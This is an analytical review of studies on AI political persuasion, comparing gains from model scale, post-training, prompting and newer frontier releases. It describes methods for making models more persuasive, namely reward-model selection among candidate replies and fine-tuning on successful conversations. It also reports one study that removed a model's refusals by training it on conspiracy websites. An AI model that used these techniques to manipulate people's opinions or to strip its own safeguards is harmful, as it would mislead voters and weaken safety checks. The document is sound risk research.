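Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that conversation "could enjoy greater returns to scale" than static messages. This is reasonable because a conversation has room for many more facts and for answers to objections. A small model might run out of good replies after two turns, while a large one could keep going.

To test the idea, the two slopes need the same units. The static-message slope is 2.9 points per tenfold increase in parameters, while the conversation slope is 1.83 points per tenfold increase in compute. If developers pre-trained all models on the same amount of text, ten times the parameters would mean ten times the compute and the two numbers would be directly comparable. But larger models usually get more text. The smallest chat-tuned model had 2.4 trillion tokens of pre-training and the largest had 15 trillion. Between these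 two models, parameters increased 810-fold, or 2.91 orders of magnitude, and compute increased about 5,060-fold, or 3.70 orders of magnitude. So each tenfold increase in parameters came with about 3.70 / 2.91 = 1.27 orders of magnitude of compute, and the conversation slope becomes

1.83 × 1.27 ≈ 2.3 points per tenfold increase in parameters.

Another way is to skip the conversion and fit an unweighted line to the ten effects from experiment 1 against the number of parameters, which gives 2.8.

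| Format | Gain per tenfold parameters | 95% interval | Sizes tested (billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static messages | 2.9 pp | 1.5 to 4.3 | 0.07 to 300 (assumed) |
| Conversation, converted from compute | 2.3 pp | 1.8 to 2.9 | 0.5 to 405 |
| Conversation, fitted to parameters | 2.8 pp | – | 0.5 to 405 |

By either method, the estimated slope is not steeper for conversation. The comparison is rough because one study surveyed Americans about American issues in 2024, the other surveyed British people about British issues, and the gain from size varies a lot between issues. The static slope is also so uncertain that the conversation slope could be steeper by about a point. But the data provide no evidence that size matters more in conversation.

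If conversation lets a larger model use more of its abilities, the advantage of conversation over static messages should grow with scale. The comparison between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 gives slightly more support to this idea. The advantage was 2.94 points for GPT-4o and 3.60 for GPT-4.5, which has about 5.5 times the estimated compute. The difference of 0.66 points fits the prediction, but its uncertainty is nearly two points either way, and the two models also differ in post-training. A proper test would give some people a static message and others a conversation for every model from the smallest to the largest, and check whether the gap widens with scale.

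The studies differ more in what they imply for larger models. For static messages, the best-fitting curve implied a gain of only 1.25 points from making models a hundred times larger than 300 billion parameters. For conversation, the line through all 17 models implies a gain of 3.19 points from a hundred times more compute. Part of this contrast comes from the choice of curve, so it doesn't establish that static messages are near a ceiling and conversations are not. Hackenburg and colleagues based the static figure on whichever curve fitted best, even though its lead was small, but in the conversation study they kept the straight line unless a curve was significantly better. If they had extrapolated the flexible curve for chat-tuned models, the two studies might look more alike.

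### Modest or reliable?

Some summaries of the study play down model size, while others stress that larger models persuade more. Beckwith's summary for the journal's publisher, *Study reveals 'levers' driving the political persuasiveness of AI chatbots*, names post-training and prompting as the dominant levers, "not model scale and personalization." The paper describes a "reliable persuasive return to model scale." Both descriptions are fair, because scale can reliably increase persuasion and still matter less than post-training and prompting.

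The slope for chat-tuned models is "reliable" in the sense that chance is very unlikely to explain it, since even the low end of its interval is 1.4 points per tenfold increase in compute. Whether 1.8 points is a large effect is a separate question.

"Modest" describes how much a developer can gain from the next increase in compute. Hackenburg and colleagues put the effect of current frontier models at 10.6 points and estimate that ten times more compute would add 1.59 points, an improvement of 15%. Doubling the compute would add about half a point. That is a small gain from a very expensive training run, and better prompts and reward modelling each added more in some of the tests.

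For someone choosing between existing models, though, size matters a lot. The smallest chat-tuned model moved people by 1.2 points and the largest by 8.7, a gap more than twice as large as any gain the team measured from post-training or prompting. Llama 3 8B, which can run on a good laptop, moved people by 5.2 points. A campaign that could afford to run the 405-billion-parameter version with the same post-training would have moved them about two-thirds more.

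## How much does post-training add?

In the British conversation experiments, the most successful post-training added two to three points to a model's persuasive effect, more than the estimated gain from ten times the compute. Other post-training added almost nothing. The experiments covered two kinds of post-training. When companies post-train a general assistant, any change in its persuasiveness may be a side effect, whereas persuasion post-training aims only to change people's opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues did the persuasion post-training themselves, so they know exactly what they changed, but they could study the companies' post-training only by comparing finished products.

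### Two versions of GPT-4o

OpenAI has released several versions of GPT-4o. In experiment 3, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk with the version of 6 August 2024, the version of 27 March 2025, GPT-4.5 or Grok-3.

| Model | Estimated compute (10²¹ FLOP) | Persuasive effect | Gap to the newer GPT-4o (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 38,100 | 11.76 pp | – |
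| GPT-4.5 | 210,000 | 10.51 pp | −1.26 (−2.12 to −0.40) |
| Grok-3 | 464,000 | 9.05 pp | −2.72 (−3.88 to −1.57) |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 38,100 | 8.62 pp | −3.15 (−3.99 to −2.32) |

The newer GPT-4o was the most persuasive of the four models, although GPT-4.5 has more than five times its estimated compute and Grok-3 about twelve times. The newer GPT-4o also beat the older version by 3.15 points, and the team uses the same compute estimate for both. Chance is unlikely to explain this gap, because the older version had nearly the same effect in all three experiments, between 8.4 and 8.6 points.

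The paper's discussion gives the gap between the two versions as 3.50 points, but that figure includes conversations in which the team had added its own persuasion method, which helped the newer version more. The 3.15-point gap comes only from the models as OpenAI released them, so it better measures the effect of OpenAI's changes.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows what those changes were. Hackenburg and colleagues write that the two versions "otherwise varied only in their post-training," but this rests on an outside estimate of scale. OpenAI might have continued pre-training on newer text, made the model more willing to follow an instruction to persuade, or trained it to give fuller answers. When told to argue with facts, the newer version increased its number of checkable claims more than the older one did, and overall a smaller share of its claims were accurate. Because OpenAI made all its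 changes at once, the comparison can't show which one made the model more persuasive.

The gap between Alibaba's and the researchers' versions of Qwen1.5-72B also suggests that company post-training matters. So does GPT-3.5's result in experiment 2, where it was about as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o despite having one-fifteenth of its estimated compute.

These gaps show how far company post-training can shift persuasiveness. They don't show how much it adds on average, because every model in the GPT-4o comparison already had extensive post-training, and another update might have made the model less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that advances at the frontier are more likely to come from new post-training techniques than from scale. They base this on comparing the largest gap they found between two versions of a model with the average gain from scale. The claim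 may be right, but one pair of versions is weak evidence for a general conclusion.

### How the researchers trained models to persuade

In experiment 2, the team tried two methods on Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 405 billion parameters that it had already chat-tuned.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model further to imitate example conversations. The researchers took their examples from experiment 1, leaving out conversations with the six weakest models. They predicted each remaining participant's final opinion from their initial opinion, the issue and personal details such as age and party. They then kept the quarter of conversations in which people had moved furthest beyond the prediction, and trained on 9,270 of them.

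Reward modelling selects among the persuader's replies without changing its parameters. The researchers trained a separate reward model (RM), a version of GPT-4o, on 56,283 conversations from experiment 1 to predict, from a conversation up to a given point, how far the person's opinion would have moved by the end. They also trained it to predict the person's next message and later ratings of the conversation, which made it less likely to memorize the examples. During experiment 2, the persuader wrote 12 candidate replies at every turn, the RM scored them, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score. This is called best-of-k selection, where k is the number of candidates.

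The team randomly assigned participants to every combination of the two methods. The table shows the persuasive effect of each, compared with the control group.

| Training | Llama 8B | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither method | 5.93 pp | 7.64 pp |
| SFT only | 6.72 pp | 7.81 pp |
| RM only | 8.97 pp | 9.76 pp |
| SFT and RM | 9.07 pp | 9.93 pp |

This design lets the researchers estimate each method's effect by averaging over conditions with and without the other. On the 8B model, the two conditions with reward modelling (RM) averaged 9.02 points and the two without it averaged 6.33, a gain of 2.7 points. On the 405B model, the gain was 2.1 points. Pooled over both models, RM added 2.32 points (95% interval 1.89 to 2.75). SFT added 0.26 points (−0.17 to 0.69), which is not significantly different from zero, and there was no sign that the methods worked better together.

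### Why did fine-tuning add so little?

Hackenburg and colleagues don't settle this, but the way they chose the examples is a plausible reason. A person's opinion can move because of mood, inattention or a careless click on the scale, regardless of the quality of the arguments. The published standard errors imply that final opinions scatter by about 15 points around what first answers predict.

Suppose that conversations truly differ in persuasiveness with a standard deviation of 3 points, close to the 3.42 that the team had found for static messages. The top quarter of a bell curve averages 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, so with a total standard deviation of 15 points, the chosen conversations would sit about 19 points above the prediction. But true differences between conversations account for only 3² / 15², or 4%, of the variance, so on average only about 0.8 of those 19 points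 would be due to the conversation itself and the rest to luck. Even a model that imitated the chosen conversations perfectly would therefore gain at most about 0.8 points.

Reward modelling gets more out of equally noisy data. The reward model learned from failures as well as successes, and the team could apply it at every turn, so small improvements added up over the conversation.

### Where the 51% comes from

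Hackenburg and colleagues don't name the comparison behind the 51% in their abstract, but it matches reward modelling on the 8B model, where the effect rose from 5.93 to 8.97 points:

8.97 / 5.93 = 1.51

The preprint describes the same change as a rise from about 6 to 9 points. SFT and RM together took the 8B model to 9.07 points, which would be a 53% increase, though the difference from RM alone could easily be due to chance.

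This is the most favorable case, because the 8B model gained the most points and also started from the lowest effect.

| Models | Effect without RM | Gain from RM | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 5.93 pp | 3.04 pp | 51% |
| Llama 405B | 7.64 pp | 2.12 pp | 28% |
| Both Llama models, pooled | 7.3 pp | 2.32 pp | 32% |
| Developer post-trained models | 9.8 pp | 0.63 pp | 6% |

The 51% gain is therefore far larger than the typical gain from post-training. It is also unrelated to the gap between the two GPT-4o versions, which is about 36% in relative terms.

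With the RM, the 8B model was more persuasive than the 405B model without it, and about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o, which scored 8.55 points in the same experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing resources could build highly persuasive systems from small open models and bypass large companies' safeguards.

That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the experiment. A laptop can run the 8B model, but the reward model that chose its replies was a version of GPT-4o that the team had trained through OpenAI's service. The reward model also needed tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants, and the persuader had to write 12 replies for each one that a participant saw. Repeating the test with a small reward model would show whether this kind of persuader needs a large company's model. The data only have to be collected once, though, and anyone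 who obtained a finished reward model could use it with many persuaders.

### Why did reward modelling add little to companies' models?

The team could not apply SFT to most of the companies' models because it had no access to their parameters. Reward modelling only requires a model that can generate several replies, so the researchers tested it on the developer post-trained models in experiments 2 and 3. In experiment 3, they raised the number of candidate replies from 12 to 20.

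| Model | Experiment | Without RM | With RM | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2 | 8.38 pp | 8.09 pp | −0.29 pp |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 2 | 8.55 pp | 8.40 pp | −0.15 pp |
| GPT-4.5 | 2 | 11.44 pp | 11.50 pp | +0.06 pp |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 3 | 8.62 pp | 8.89 pp | +0.27 pp |
| Grok-3 | 3 | 9.05 pp | 9.66 pp | +0.61 pp |
| GPT-4.5 | 3 | 10.51 pp | 11.78 pp | +1.27 pp |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 3 | 11.76 pp | 12.74 pp | +0.98 pp |

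Pooled over models, the gain was −0.08 points in experiment 2 and +0.80 in experiment 3. The two results are compatible, since experiment 2 had far fewer conversations with these models and its interval (−1.05 to 0.88) includes 0.80. Weighting both experiments by their precision gives a gain of 0.63 points (0.21 to 1.05), about a quarter of the gain for the Llama models.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that company post-training makes a model's replies more consistent, which leaves the RM less to choose from. If all 12 candidates are equally persuasive, the best of them is no better than the first. A simple formula shows how much the spread matters:

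gain per turn = accuracy × spread × expected maximum

The spread is the standard deviation of the candidates' true persuasiveness. The expected maximum is how many standard deviations above the mean the best of k random draws from a bell curve falls, on average. It is 0.56 for 2 draws, 1.63 for 12, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. Accuracy is the correlation between the RM's scores and the candidates' true persuasiveness. An RM with an accuracy of 1 always picks the most persuasive candidate, while one with an accuracy of 0 picks at random, which produces no gain.

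The next table uses invented values for accuracy and spread. It assumes that there are 12 candidates, that a conversation lasts seven turns (the average), and that the gains from each turn add up.

| Spread among candidates | Accuracy of the RM | Gain per turn | Gain over seven turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 pp | 1.0 | 1.14 pp | 8.0 pp |
| 0.7 pp | 0.3 | 0.34 pp | 2.4 pp |
| 0.2 pp | 0.3 | 0.10 pp | 0.7 pp |
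| 0.7 pp | 0.09 | 0.10 pp | 0.7 pp |

The second row comes close to the measured gain for the Llama models, so an RM that is right only slightly more often than chance could have produced that gain. The last two rows come close to the gain for companies' models. In one, the replies are more alike, as Hackenburg and colleagues suggest, and in the other, they differ just as much but the RM is worse at telling which is better. The RM could be worse if, for instance, it had learned mainly to spot the clumsy replies that weaker models write and companies' models rarely do. We can't tell from the gains alone which explanation is right. Researchers could test them by showing people randomly chosen replies and checking, separately for each model, how well the RM's scores predict the change in opinion.

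The formula also shows that extra candidates help less and less. Going from 12 to 20 raises the expected maximum by only 15%, so the larger number of candidates in experiment 3 can't explain why its results were better. Even 100 candidates would give a gain only about 50% larger than 12 did, and would take eight times as much computation.

A more promising way to increase the gain would be to have the RM choose among more varied replies. In these experiments, all the candidates for a reply followed the same instruction, such as to tell stories or cite facts. This let the researchers separate the RM's effect from the prompt's, but it also made the candidates more alike. They therefore call their result a likely lower bound and expect that an RM choosing among replies generated with different prompts would do better. That seems plausible, although such an RM might mostly learn to prefer the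 prompt that already works best, and a campaign could get that part of the gain without an RM by using that prompt every time.

Reward modelling also didn't make the open models as persuasive as the best company model. Llama 405B with the RM reached 9.76 points, while the newer GPT-4o reached 11.76 without it. These figures come from different experiments, but they are roughly comparable because both experiments used the same 697 issues and the older GPT-4o had nearly the same effect in each. Whatever OpenAI did to its general assistant made it more persuasive than a model of similar estimated compute that the researchers had deliberately tried to make persuasive.

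### A 2026 test of successive training stages

In October 2026, Antony Dalmiere and colleagues reported a test of three training stages in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*. They recruited 835 Americans on Prolific, who each rated their agreement with statements on ten political and social issues, read a text about each issue, and rated their agreement again. The team used a language model as a judge only during training, to check whether different training settings produced coherent text.

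The researchers started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B from which another developer had removed most of the tendency to refuse requests. They then trained it in stages:

1. They trained it on web pages promoting conspiracy theories, because the original still refused some requests to make a text more persuasive.
2. They applied SFT with arguments from a persuasion dataset that Anthropic had published.
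3. They applied preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of texts to make it favor the better one. In each pair, both texts argued for the same claim, but one had moved its reader's rating further.

Each participant read texts from one of these stages, from GPT-4, or a neutral text. All the models received personal details about the reader.

| Text | Participants | Average change in agreement |
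|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | 156 | 0.056 |
| Conspiracy training only | 164 | 0.103 |
| Conspiracy training and persuasive SFT | 175 | 0.178 |
| All three stages | 176 | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 164 | 0.055 |

These changes are in units of the study's agreement scale, not percentage points. Persuasive SFT increased the change by 0.30 standard deviations over conspiracy training alone, a significant difference. Preference optimization added another 0.03, which was not significant, but the study had so few participants that the true gain could be as high as about 0.24. The 0.30 figure can't be compared directly with effects in other studies, because it uses the standard deviation of each person's average change across ten issues, which varies much less between people than opinions do.

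The gain from SFT appears to contradict experiment 2. Dalmiere and colleagues present the gain as consistent with the levers study, which they cite as evidence for targeted SFT, but that study found no significant gain from SFT and a clear gain from reward modelling.

The two results may be compatible, because the models started with different abilities. The Llama models in experiment 2 could already hold a conversation and argue for a position when asked. The model in the 2026 experiment had just learned to write like a conspiracy website, so some of the gain from SFT may have come from learning to argue for a given claim at all. Among the static messages of 2024, too, models that were better at completing the basic task tended to be more persuasive. The 2026 experiment can't test this explanation, because no participants read texts from the original Llama model or from one that had received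 persuasive SFT without the conspiracy training.

Other features of the experiment call for caution. GPT-4 had a persuasive prompt and the reader's personal details, yet its texts moved people no more than the neutral text did. This is hard to reconcile with the larger static-message study, in which GPT-4 Turbo was one of the strongest models. A supplementary analysis estimates that GPT-4 beat the neutral text by 0.127 among people with a middling starting opinion, which conflicts with the two groups' practically identical average changes. The team did not register its analysis plan in advance, which it attributes to an oversight. The experiment gives some evidence that SFT can make a weak persuader better, but little evidence of how much it would add to a capable one.

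### Persuasion training without human audiences

Other researchers have trained models to persuade but have not measured the effect on people's opinions. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to persuade another language model, Llama 3.1 8B. The trained model became more persuasive to that listener and to two other models not used in training, so the gain was not specific to one listener. It remained less persuasive than frontier models. Whether these gains carry over to people is unknown, since all three listeners were language models of about the same size and may share weaknesses that people don't have.

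In earlier work that Dalmiere and colleagues describe, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on a different human response, likes on tweets. They used 1.57 million pairs of similar promotional tweets in which one had earned many more likes than the other, and reported that their model outperformed others such as GPT-4. But people can like a tweet without changing their minds.

*Emergent Persuasion* (2025) tested whether a model will try to persuade without being asked. After SFT on harmless persuasion data, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct attempted persuasion more often in most categories of a standard test, including on harmful topics. Adjusting the model's internal activity while it ran, without further training, had only a slight effect. The experiment did not measure whether the attempts would persuade anyone. The results suggest that training for one purpose can change how a model persuades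 in other settings, and the paper recommends that companies and policymakers consider rules for disclosing post-training. Such disclosure would also help explain why one version of GPT-4o persuaded people so much better than another.

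## Are newer frontier models more persuasive than older ones?

Newer models have often persuaded people more than the models they replaced, but there is less evidence for this than for the effect of scale. Few experiments have tested old and new models at the same time, on the same issues, and with people from the same pool.

Whether newer models are more persuasive is a different question from whether larger ones are. A new release usually differs from the previous one in size, pre-training text and post-training, so comparing releases measures the combined effect of these changes. The comparison helps show how the latest chatbot could affect public opinion, but it can't show which change was responsible. A newer model can be more persuasive without being larger, as the two versions of GPT-4o suggest.

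### Anthropic's comparison of Claude models

In April 2024, Anthropic published a comparison of five of its models from three generations. Two were "compact" models, which are smaller and cheaper to run (Claude Instant 1.2 and Claude 3 Haiku), and the other three were each its most capable model at release (Claude 1.3, Claude 2 and Claude 3 Opus).

Each model wrote arguments of about 250 words for 56 claims on topics such as content moderation and the ethics of space exploration. The team chose these topics because it expected few people to have firm views on them. It used four prompts, including one that allowed the model to invent facts and sources, and averaged the results. The study's 3,832 participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument for it, and rated their support again. Three people judged each argument, so if a model wrote one argument per claim and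 prompt, its score came from about 670 pairs of ratings.

Within both groups, each generation was more persuasive than the one before. Claude 3 Opus scored highest of the five models. Arguments written by humans scored higher still, but the difference was not significant.

The experiment had no group that rated the same claims twice without reading an argument. For its control, the team showed people arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and found almost no change. That result is little evidence of how far answers drift on open questions, where people are less sure of their first answer. The drift would affect all five models equally, though, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the size of the effects.

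Anthropic calls the result a "scaling trend," in which models become more persuasive as they get "larger and more capable." The data support a trend across generations, but Anthropic didn't publish the models' sizes, and their training also differed. The static-message experiment from the same spring makes the trend look less steep, since Claude 3 Opus was not significantly more persuasive there than an open model with 7 billion parameters.

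### Four companies' models in 2025

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) is the largest comparison of recent models. It tested seven models from four companies in two experiments with 19,145 Prolific participants. Both experiments covered the same two American policies, raising the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour and letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state tuition at state colleges.

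Study 1 took place in August 2025 with 12,988 people. On immigration, the team randomly assigned participants to a conversation with a model that argued for the policy, a 43-second video of a person arguing for it, or a placebo video on an unrelated topic. On the minimum wage, the models argued against the increase. The team had planned a video for this issue too, but a technical fault showed the participants assigned to it a blank page, so the team added them to the placebo group. In place of the missing result, the team used the effect of a similar advertisement from their own earlier study, reweighted to match the new participants.

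Afterwards, people rated the policy on a five-point scale. The main results measure the share of people who ended up on the model's side, counting neutral answers as not on its side. An effect of 0.224 means this share was 22.4 percentage points higher than in the placebo group. This is a different unit from a shift in average opinion on a 0–100 scale.

| Study 1 | Rise in share supporting in-state tuition | Rise in share opposing the $15 minimum wage |
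|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.9 points | 14.1 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.0 points | 11.7 points |
| Grok 4 | 18.8 points | 12.7 points |
| Campaign advertisement | 13.5 points | 5.9 points (from the earlier study) |

Every model beat the advertisement. On average, the models raised support for in-state tuition by 20.3 points, 1.5 times as much as the video did. But people could talk with a model for up to 500 seconds, nearly twelve times the length of the video. The comparison is fair for a campaign deciding what to offer someone who will sit through either, but it doesn't show that the models were more persuasive per minute. The minimum-wage comparison is even weaker. Before reweighting, the advertisement's effect was 9.7 points. Reweighting cut it by about 40%, although the two groups of participants differed only slightly on the characteristics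 the team measured.

Study 2 followed in November 2025 with 6,157 people. It replaced three of the four models with newer ones and dropped the advertisement. Unlike in Study 1, each participant first had to say whether they agreed or disagreed with the policy, and the model then argued for the opposite view. This produced four combinations of issue and side, which Chen and colleagues pooled into one estimate per model.

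| Study 2 | Rise in share on the model's side (95% interval) | Shift in average opinion, converted to a 0–100 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 points (8.7 to 28.6) | 14.4 pp |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 points (9.9 to 21.3) | 14.1 pp |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 points (6.5 to 23.0) | 13.0 pp |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 points (5.9 to 17.8) | 10.3 pp |

The last column shows the published effects on the five-point scale multiplied by 25, because one step on that scale is a quarter of its range.

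The intervals overlap a lot, which makes the ranking look less certain than it is. They are wide mainly because all four models did much better on some combinations than on others. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, won over 31.4 points of those who had opposed in-state tuition but only 7.1 points of those who had supported it. Comparing models within each combination removes most of this variation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was ahead of Grok 4 in all four combinations, by 2.2 to 12.3 points. Weighting the four gaps by their precision gives an average of about 6.7 points, with an interval of roughly 4 to 10.

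Claude's lead over GPT-5 is much less secure. Claude led by 3.1 points in the share of people on the model's side, but by almost nothing in average opinion. GPT-5 was also clearly better than Claude at turning supporters of in-state tuition against it. The result also depends on the prompt. Half of the conversations used an information prompt, which raised Claude's effect and lowered GPT-5's, while GPT-5 was more persuasive with the plain prompt. "Claude is the most persuasive" is a reasonable summary of both studies, but the ranking is not a fixed property of the models.

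The models were more effective arguing for a policy, which was the more Democratic position on both issues, than arguing against it. Chen and colleagues didn't assign sides at random, so the gap may reflect differences between the people who held each view. The sample also included few opponents of a $15 minimum wage, so the estimates for that group are especially uncertain.

### Did better general abilities cause the gains?

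Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in models' general capabilities "drive a substantial increase in their political persuasiveness." Their main evidence is a comparison with their earlier study, in which Claude 3.5 was no more persuasive than campaign advertisements in a similar setting. The 2025 models were more persuasive than the advertisements, so they appear to be more persuasive than Claude 3.5.

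Neither new study included Claude 3.5, however, so the contrast comes from experiments run at different times with different participants. The same problem affects any comparison between Study 1 and Study 2. Gemini 3 raised support for in-state tuition by 25.2 points, against 20.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Gemini 3 talked only with people who opposed the policy. In Study 1, many people already supported it and could not add to the rise.

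Both studies tested Grok 4, so it can serve as a baseline. They also share two combinations of issue and side, arguing for in-state tuition and arguing against the $15 minimum wage. If the change in design affected all models equally, a newer model that had improved would lead Grok 4 by more than its predecessor did. The table shows these leads, calculated from the published estimates, in percentage points of the share of people on the model's side.

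| Replacement | Lead over Grok 4 on in-state tuition | Lead over Grok 4 on the minimum wage | Average change in lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → Sonnet 4.5 | 3.6 → 12.3 | 3.2 → 6.0 | +5.8 (1.2 to 10.3) |
| GPT-4.1 → GPT-5 | 0.2 → 3.4 | −1.0 → 3.8 | +4.0 (−0.5 to 8.5) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash → Gemini 3 | 2.1 → 6.1 | 1.4 → 3.2 | +2.9 (−1.5 to 7.3) |

All six leads grew, which fits the idea that newer models are more persuasive, but only Claude's average gain is clearly above zero. The same calculation with average opinion gives smaller gains of about 3.7 points on the 0–100 scale for Claude, 1.7 for Gemini and 1.2 for GPT. Again, only Claude's interval excludes zero.

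The intervals are approximate and reflect only random variation in who took part. They don't account for several ways the measure itself could be wrong.

- The three gains are not independent. If Grok 4 happened to do badly in Study 2, all three newer models would seem to have improved.
- Grok 4 may not have behaved the same way twice. Its side of a typical conversation ran to 648 words in Study 1 and 579 in Study 2, although this may simply reflect the different people it talked with.
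- Some models may be better than others at persuading opponents in particular. Claude could have had this strength already in Study 1, where the mix of participants would have partly hidden it.
- The replacements are not all alike. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took over from a model in the same product line, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash belonged to Google's faster and cheaper line.

Including the older models in Study 2 would have avoided most of these problems. At about 1,200 people per model, a direct test of all three replacements would have required around 3,600 more participants.

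Even if the newer models are more persuasive, general ability may not be the reason. Chen and colleagues cite xAI's report that Grok 4 scored 50.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, about double the score of OpenAI's o3. Yet Grok 4 was the least persuasive model in Study 2 and close to the bottom in Study 1, where the other models included GPT-4.1 and the lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash. If general ability were the main cause, Grok 4 should have been more persuasive.

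The companies' post-training is at least as plausible an explanation. Claude came first in both studies and Grok came last or nearly last, as one would expect if each company's post-training methods carried over from one release to the next. Two studies of two issues can't separate the effect of post-training from that of general ability. A test would need several models of different ability from each company, and enough participants to see whether persuasiveness increases with ability within each company as well as between companies.

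### Models from 2026

The experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and included newer models. The six persuaders were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main comparisons pool them into a single AI effect of roughly 13 to 14 points over the control group, depending on which studies the researchers include.

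This is higher than the 11.76 points for the newer GPT-4o, the most persuasive model in the British experiments of spring 2025, but the difference doesn't show that models improved in between. In the later experiments, elite debaters chose the ten issues they expected to argue most persuasively, every model used the information prompt that had worked best before, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes instead of nine. Any of these changes could account for a two-point gap. The six models also included GPT-4o, so the pooled effect doesn't measure new models alone.

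The researchers chose Claude Opus 4.6 for their final experiment, on charity donations, as "the consistently best-performing model in previous studies." This fits the ranking by Chen and colleagues despite different issues, a different country and newer models, which makes a lasting advantage for Claude more believable. It is weaker evidence for progress from one generation to the next, because the project probably tested Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.6 in different rounds. Most conversations in the first two studies took place around November 2025, and Anthropic released Opus 4.6 only in February 2026.

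The researchers analyzed each study separately and found no meaningful differences between the estimates. If the later round used newer models, this is evidence against a large jump in persuasiveness over those months, but only weak evidence, because an average over several models can hide a gain by one of them.

### Google DeepMind's tests of successive Gemini models

Companies also test their own models before release. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets a threshold for each type of risk to determine when a model needs extra safeguards. The manipulation threshold, which the company calls exploratory, covers models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, enough that severe harm could reasonably be expected.

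Google DeepMind repeats its persuasion test on successive models, which makes it unusually useful for comparing them. The company's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a version with 610 British participants from Prolific. One group talked with a model that was told to persuade them of a set position and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The other read flashcards with common arguments for or against the same position. The researchers measured how far people's opinions moved and whether they were willing to sign a petition or donate to a related cause.

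Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro both beat the flashcards on most measures, with no significant difference between the two models. This is the closest thing to a direct test of a new release against its predecessor, but it was small. Even with 421 people per model, the number the company gives for the group that talked with a chatbot, two equally persuasive models could differ by chance by up to about seven percentage points on a yes-or-no measure. A real gain of three to six points, the size the Grok 4 yardstick suggests, could easily have gone unnoticed.

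Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that the model's largest odds ratio for belief change was 3.6, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. At that ratio, if 20 in 100 flashcard readers changed their minds, the model would change the minds of about 47 in 100 people.

Gemini 3.1 Pro builds on Gemini 3 Pro, so this comparison holds more of the model constant than most. Its general abilities improved, with its average score on a set of machine-learning research tasks rising from 1.04 to 1.27, where 1 is the level of a human expert's solution. It got better at research without getting better at persuasion, which is evidence that gains in one don't automatically produce gains in the other. The evidence is limited because the company compared only the largest of several odds ratios. The largest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, and two models can have the same maximum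 while differing on the other odds ratios.

These odds ratios also can't be converted into the persuasive effects reported in the rest of the literature. The flashcards contained arguments, so the comparison measures how much a model adds beyond reading them, not how far it moves people compared with a control group that saw nothing. Google DeepMind (2026) says its tests of new models build on the evaluations in its broader study of manipulation, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*.

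### Willingness to persuade is a separate trait

The Gemini 3 Pro test also measured how often a model uses manipulative techniques, such as pressure or appeals to fear, whether or not they work. Gemini 3 Pro used them more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both when told to persuade and when told only to help someone decide. The company saw no evidence that this made the model more effective.

Some comparisons of newer and older models measure only whether a model will try to persuade. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, the research organization FAR.AI asked models to argue for harmful acts such as mass murder and torture. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost all of these requests, while the older Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted 35% of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 attempted fewer than 10%, continuing a decline in attempts by both companies' models.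 The test had no human audience, so it doesn't show whether the arguments would have convinced anyone.

Refusals hardly matter on ordinary political issues. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, the models accepted the task in every Study 1 conversation, and the only refusal in Study 2 was by Claude, which argued both sides instead. The differences in persuasiveness between those models therefore come from how well they argued, and the most obvious possible explanation is how much information they included in a conversation.

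## Does giving more information explain the gains?

More information probably explains a good part of the gains. Models that make more factual claims in a conversation are usually more persuasive, and models became less persuasive when researchers barred them from using facts or slowed them to human speed. But no experiment has changed only the number of claims, and one large study found no overall benefit from telling models to argue with facts.

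Based on the British conversation experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues propose that scale, post-training and prompting increase persuasion largely by raising information density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. "Rents rose by 8% last year" is a fact-checkable claim, while "tenants deserve better" is not. A larger model has more facts to draw on, post-training can teach it to give fuller answers, and a prompt can tell it to use the facts it has.

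The team had GPT-4o list every checkable claim in the 668,823 messages that models wrote in about 91,000 persuasive conversations. It listed 466,769, or 0.70 per message, and the average conversation contained 5.6. Two professional fact-checkers also counted the claims in 198 messages, and their counts had a correlation of 0.87 with GPT-4o's. The team picked these messages to spread evenly between 0 and 10 claims, which makes a high correlation easier to reach than in a random sample. The count also gives every claim equal weight, whether it is trivial or decisive.

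### Eight ways to argue

These are the eight instructions that the team assigned to the models at random:

- **Basic:** be as persuasive as possible, with no particular strategy.
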